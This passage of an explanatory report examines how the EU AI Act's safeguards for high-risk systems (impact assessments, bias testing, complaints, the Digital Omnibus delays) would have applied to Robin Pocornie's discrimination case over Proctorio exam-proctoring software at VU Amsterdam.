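Welfare offices, universities and employers can't rely on the exemptions for police, migration and national security, so the Act's ordinary safeguards apply to their high-risk systems. These safeguards make it more likely that someone will check an algorithm for bias before it reaches the public. But they leave most of the checking to the company that sells the algorithm, and the people affected have no right to see the test results.

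The center and its allies had asked for much more in the July 2023 statement, which Access Now published. The table compares their accountability demands with the adopted law.

| July 2023 demand | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Every deployer of a high-risk system assesses its effect on fundamental rights and publishes the result | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services; only public authorities publish a summary |
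| Deployers involve civil society and affected people in the assessment | Optional |
| Every deployer of a high-risk system registers its use | Public authorities only |
| People learn when AI affects them and can ask for information | Yes for many high-risk systems, with a right to an explanation of some decisions |
| People can complain to a national authority | Yes |
| Public-interest groups can complain and represent people | They can complain, but can represent people only in limited cases |
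| Effective remedies | No new right to compensation |
| EU companies follow the same rules when their systems affect people abroad | No |
| All AI systems are accessible to disabled people | High-risk systems only |

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament added the requirement and the member states contested it, according to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University. In the final law, the duty to carry out an assessment falls mainly on the public sector. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do an assessment, although hiring software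 is on the high-risk list.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they may suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the assessment's results on a standard form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Outside policing and migration, public authorities also put a summary in the public EU database. The full assessment can stay private, and a company that runs a public service on its own behalf doesn't have to publish even a summary.

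The Act also doesn't require anyone to consult the people at risk. Recital 96 (Springlex, 2024) only suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Negotiators removed a firmer duty late in the talks, according to Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), an analysis by several coalition groups.

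Suppose a city plans to score benefit claims for fraud. It could write in its Article 27 assessment that migrant families may face more investigations, that a caseworker will review every high score and that people can object. This might satisfy Article 27 even if the city never found out whether the scores were biased. The coalition complained that deployers don't have to decide whether a risk is acceptable or prevent it where possible. This criticism of Article 27 is fair, although the provider must reduce risks before selling the system and equality law still forbids the city from discriminating.

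The assessment may be most useful as evidence, because a city that wrote down a risk and then ignored it could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen the harm. Gill-Pedro is more optimistic and calls the assessment "a critical lever" for member states that want to protect fundamental rights.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk?

These safeguards apply only to high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal classed every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk, but Parliament and the Council both wanted to exempt those that posed little risk. Access Now's *Joint statement*, a letter from September 2023, opposed letting developers decide whether their own systems were exempt. It warned that regulators would lack the resources to check these decisions, which would put responsible developers at a disadvantage.

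The negotiators kept an exemption but limited it. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and is meant only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
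- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

Software that finds duplicate benefit applications would probably qualify for the exemption, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour or reliability. The high-risk rules would therefore apply to a fraud model like the one in the childcare benefits scandal and to software that ranks job applicants. This limit on the exemption addresses much of the objection, because tools that score people are among the most likely to discriminate.

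The Act's safeguards could still miss some risky tools. Suppose a program summarises asylum or benefit files for caseworkers and emphasises missing documents in some groups' files. The provider could call this a preparatory task, though a regulator might argue that the summaries evaluate people and count as profiling.

The final procedure is also weaker than the one Parliament proposed, which required the provider to notify a national authority and gave the authority three months to respond. Under the Act, the provider records its reasons, registers the system and can start selling it. A regulator can ask for the reasons later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Providers of police and migration tools must register such exemptions in the closed part of the database, although the coalition wrote in 2024 that they don't have to register them.

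### Looking for bias

Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names three data problems in its title, all of which could affect exam software. If the training photos include few dark faces, the software may fail to detect them. If it is trained to recognise cheating from the decisions of invigilators who suspected Black students more often, it may also flag Black students more often. And if it treats background noise as a warning sign, it may penalise students in crowded homes, who may more often belong to minorities. These faults require different tests. The paper uses earlier research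 to examine which biases lead to discriminatory models and how much evidence a provider needs to show that it has done enough.

The Act sets no maximum gap between groups' error rates. A provider might find that its software fails twice as often for Black students, halve the gap and argue that this was appropriate. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but they are late. Even with a numerical limit, measurements may not settle whether software discriminates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which judges discrimination complaints, asked the computer scientist Hilde Weerts how well quantitative methods work and whether they fit the law. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that such methods are not enough on their own.

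Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, notes in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) that companies will mostly check their own compliance, as they do under other EU product safety rules. A regulator can still investigate later.

Testing for racial bias also raises a privacy problem. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a provider must know or at least estimate who belongs to which group, but the GDPR normally prohibits processing data on ethnicity. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems when such data were "strictly necessary". As *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) explains, this is a stricter test than "necessary", which the EU's Court of Justice already interprets narrowly.

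The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 widened the exception. The new Article 4a also lets deployers, and providers of AI that isn't high-risk, use sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also secure the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

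A city can now use ethnicity data to test its own fraud model, which is an improvement. But Article 4a doesn't require such tests, and the ban on sharing would prevent the city from giving the data to an outside group that wanted to repeat one. Some residents may also hesitate to provide such data because of how the Dutch tax authority used nationality.

### Complaints and remedies

Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The center is a foundation, which is a legal person, so it could complain, although the coalition wrote in 2024 that public-interest organisations had no such right. It would not need to find a victim first, which is valuable when people don't know they were scored.

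The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or to compensation. Anyone who wants damages has to sue under other law, such as equality law or the GDPR. Approved organisations can use the Act to bring collective cases for consumers against companies, but that would be little help to parents in a dispute with a benefits office. The coalition therefore seems largely right that the complaint procedure "lacks teeth".

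The center doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the adopted Act. The coalition's analysis lists Bits of Freedom as a contributor but not the center, so the center doesn't necessarily share its verdict. A case the center supported shows its view of the law on algorithmic discrimination more clearly.

### Robin Pocornie's case

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that checked through the webcam that students were present and watched for cheating. Pocornie, who is Black, said it often failed to detect her face. She got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times she lost access to the questions and had to log in again. According to *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* (Jansen Reventlow, 2023), she had to take exams with a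 bright light shining in her face.

The center helped her bring the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute's decisions aren't binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages, as Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) points out.

In its interim ruling of December 2022, the Institute held that Pocornie had presented enough facts for a presumption of discrimination, so the university had to prove that the software hadn't discriminated. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Pocornie couldn't examine the software, so the Institute let her rely on this general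 research. The university cited an external study that Proctorio had commissioned, but the study wasn't public. The university's own data didn't sufficiently compare her with other students.

The university then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. At the center's request, Bits of Freedom analysed the report and argued that it didn't prove the software was free of discrimination, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023).

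The Institute nevertheless ruled in October 2023 that the university hadn't discriminated by using Proctorio. Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the Institute accepted that Pocornie's login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute also excused the university for not testing the software for discrimination beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information.

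Pocornie won on one point. The university took seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised, but VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) says only that the university hadn't handled the complaint "with sufficient care".

The center said the judgment showed "how difficult it is to legally prove that an algorithm discriminates". Jansen Reventlow, a human rights lawyer, accused the Institute of believing tech companies over Black women. That accusation isn't quite fair, since the university had also offered specific explanations for the failed logins. Her stronger point was that the university had failed to investigate the software before buying it. She also cited a test by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws in which Proctorio's software had trouble with Black faces.

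Proctorio agreed in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that face detection depends on lighting. The effect of lighting may itself depend on skin colour, because darker skin reflects less light. A dim room may therefore cause more trouble for a Black student than for a white one.

Bits of Freedom's main objection was that the Institute looked at Pocornie's case in isolation. Suppose the software locks out 13 of every 100 Black students and 10 of every 100 white students, and that bad connections and other ordinary causes affect both groups equally. Those causes would explain 10 of the 13 lockouts among Black students, so most of the Black students who were locked out would lose a case about the cause of their own problem, even though the software was biased. The Institute could have avoided this by asking how the software treated dark-skinned students as a group.

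### Would the Act have helped her?

Annex III lists software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests, so Proctorio's product would be high-risk. Jansen Reventlow reports that the software gave each student a "suspicion score", which is probably profiling, so the company could hardly exempt it as a narrow procedural tool. A separate program that only checked for a face would have a stronger claim to that exemption, but it could still keep someone out of an exam.

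Proctorio would be the provider and VU Amsterdam the deployer. The university belongs to a private foundation, but it provides a public service, so it would have to do an impact assessment.

| Duty | Who owes it | What might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the data for bias and reduce it | Proctorio | The software might have detected dark faces more reliably |
| Document accuracy, including for specific groups where appropriate | Proctorio | The Institute could have asked for these figures |
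| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | VU Amsterdam | The university would have had to consider which students the software might harm |
| Assign trained people to oversee the system | VU Amsterdam | Someone might have helped her during the exam |

These duties might have prevented the problem, which would have been better for Pocornie than winning a case. They would also have weakened the university's excuse that it relied on Proctorio. They would not have removed it, because Article 27 requires deployers to take the provider's information into account and lets them rely on an existing assessment by the provider.

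The Act would make discrimination only a little easier to prove. It doesn't change the burden of proof, which Pocornie had already shifted to the university without it. She would have no right to see Proctorio's technical files. Her right to an explanation applies to decisions that significantly affect someone, and the university could argue that a failed face check wasn't a decision. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

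The Institute would gain more. Under Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation for a high-risk system and, if that doesn't settle the matter, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The Institute could use this power if the Dutch government has put it on the list of such bodies. A test on faces of different skin colours would be much better evidence than an unpublished study or a report by the university's own professor. But it would help Pocornie only if the Institute gave weight to the results for dark-skinned people as a group, and not just to her own internet connection and glasses.

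### The Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus moved the main rules for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. That is a reasonable argument for some delay, because Article 10 tells providers little about acceptable levels of bias, but the delay also makes people wait longer for protection.

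The Omnibus also made several smaller changes. Providers that exempt a listed system must still register it, but with less information. Equality bodies now request a system's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any other powers they have to ask companies directly. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Civil society groups wrote joint letters against the Omnibus in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether the center signed any.

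The treatment of older systems could matter more than the new dates. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The 2030 deadline for older systems covers only those meant for public authorities, and it's unclear whether a university run by a private foundation counts as one. If it doesn't, it could buy exam software in 2031 that the Act never required anyone to check for bias. Replacing a face detector that works badly on dark skin might count as a significant change and bring the whole product under the rules, which would give the provider a reason to keep the old detector.
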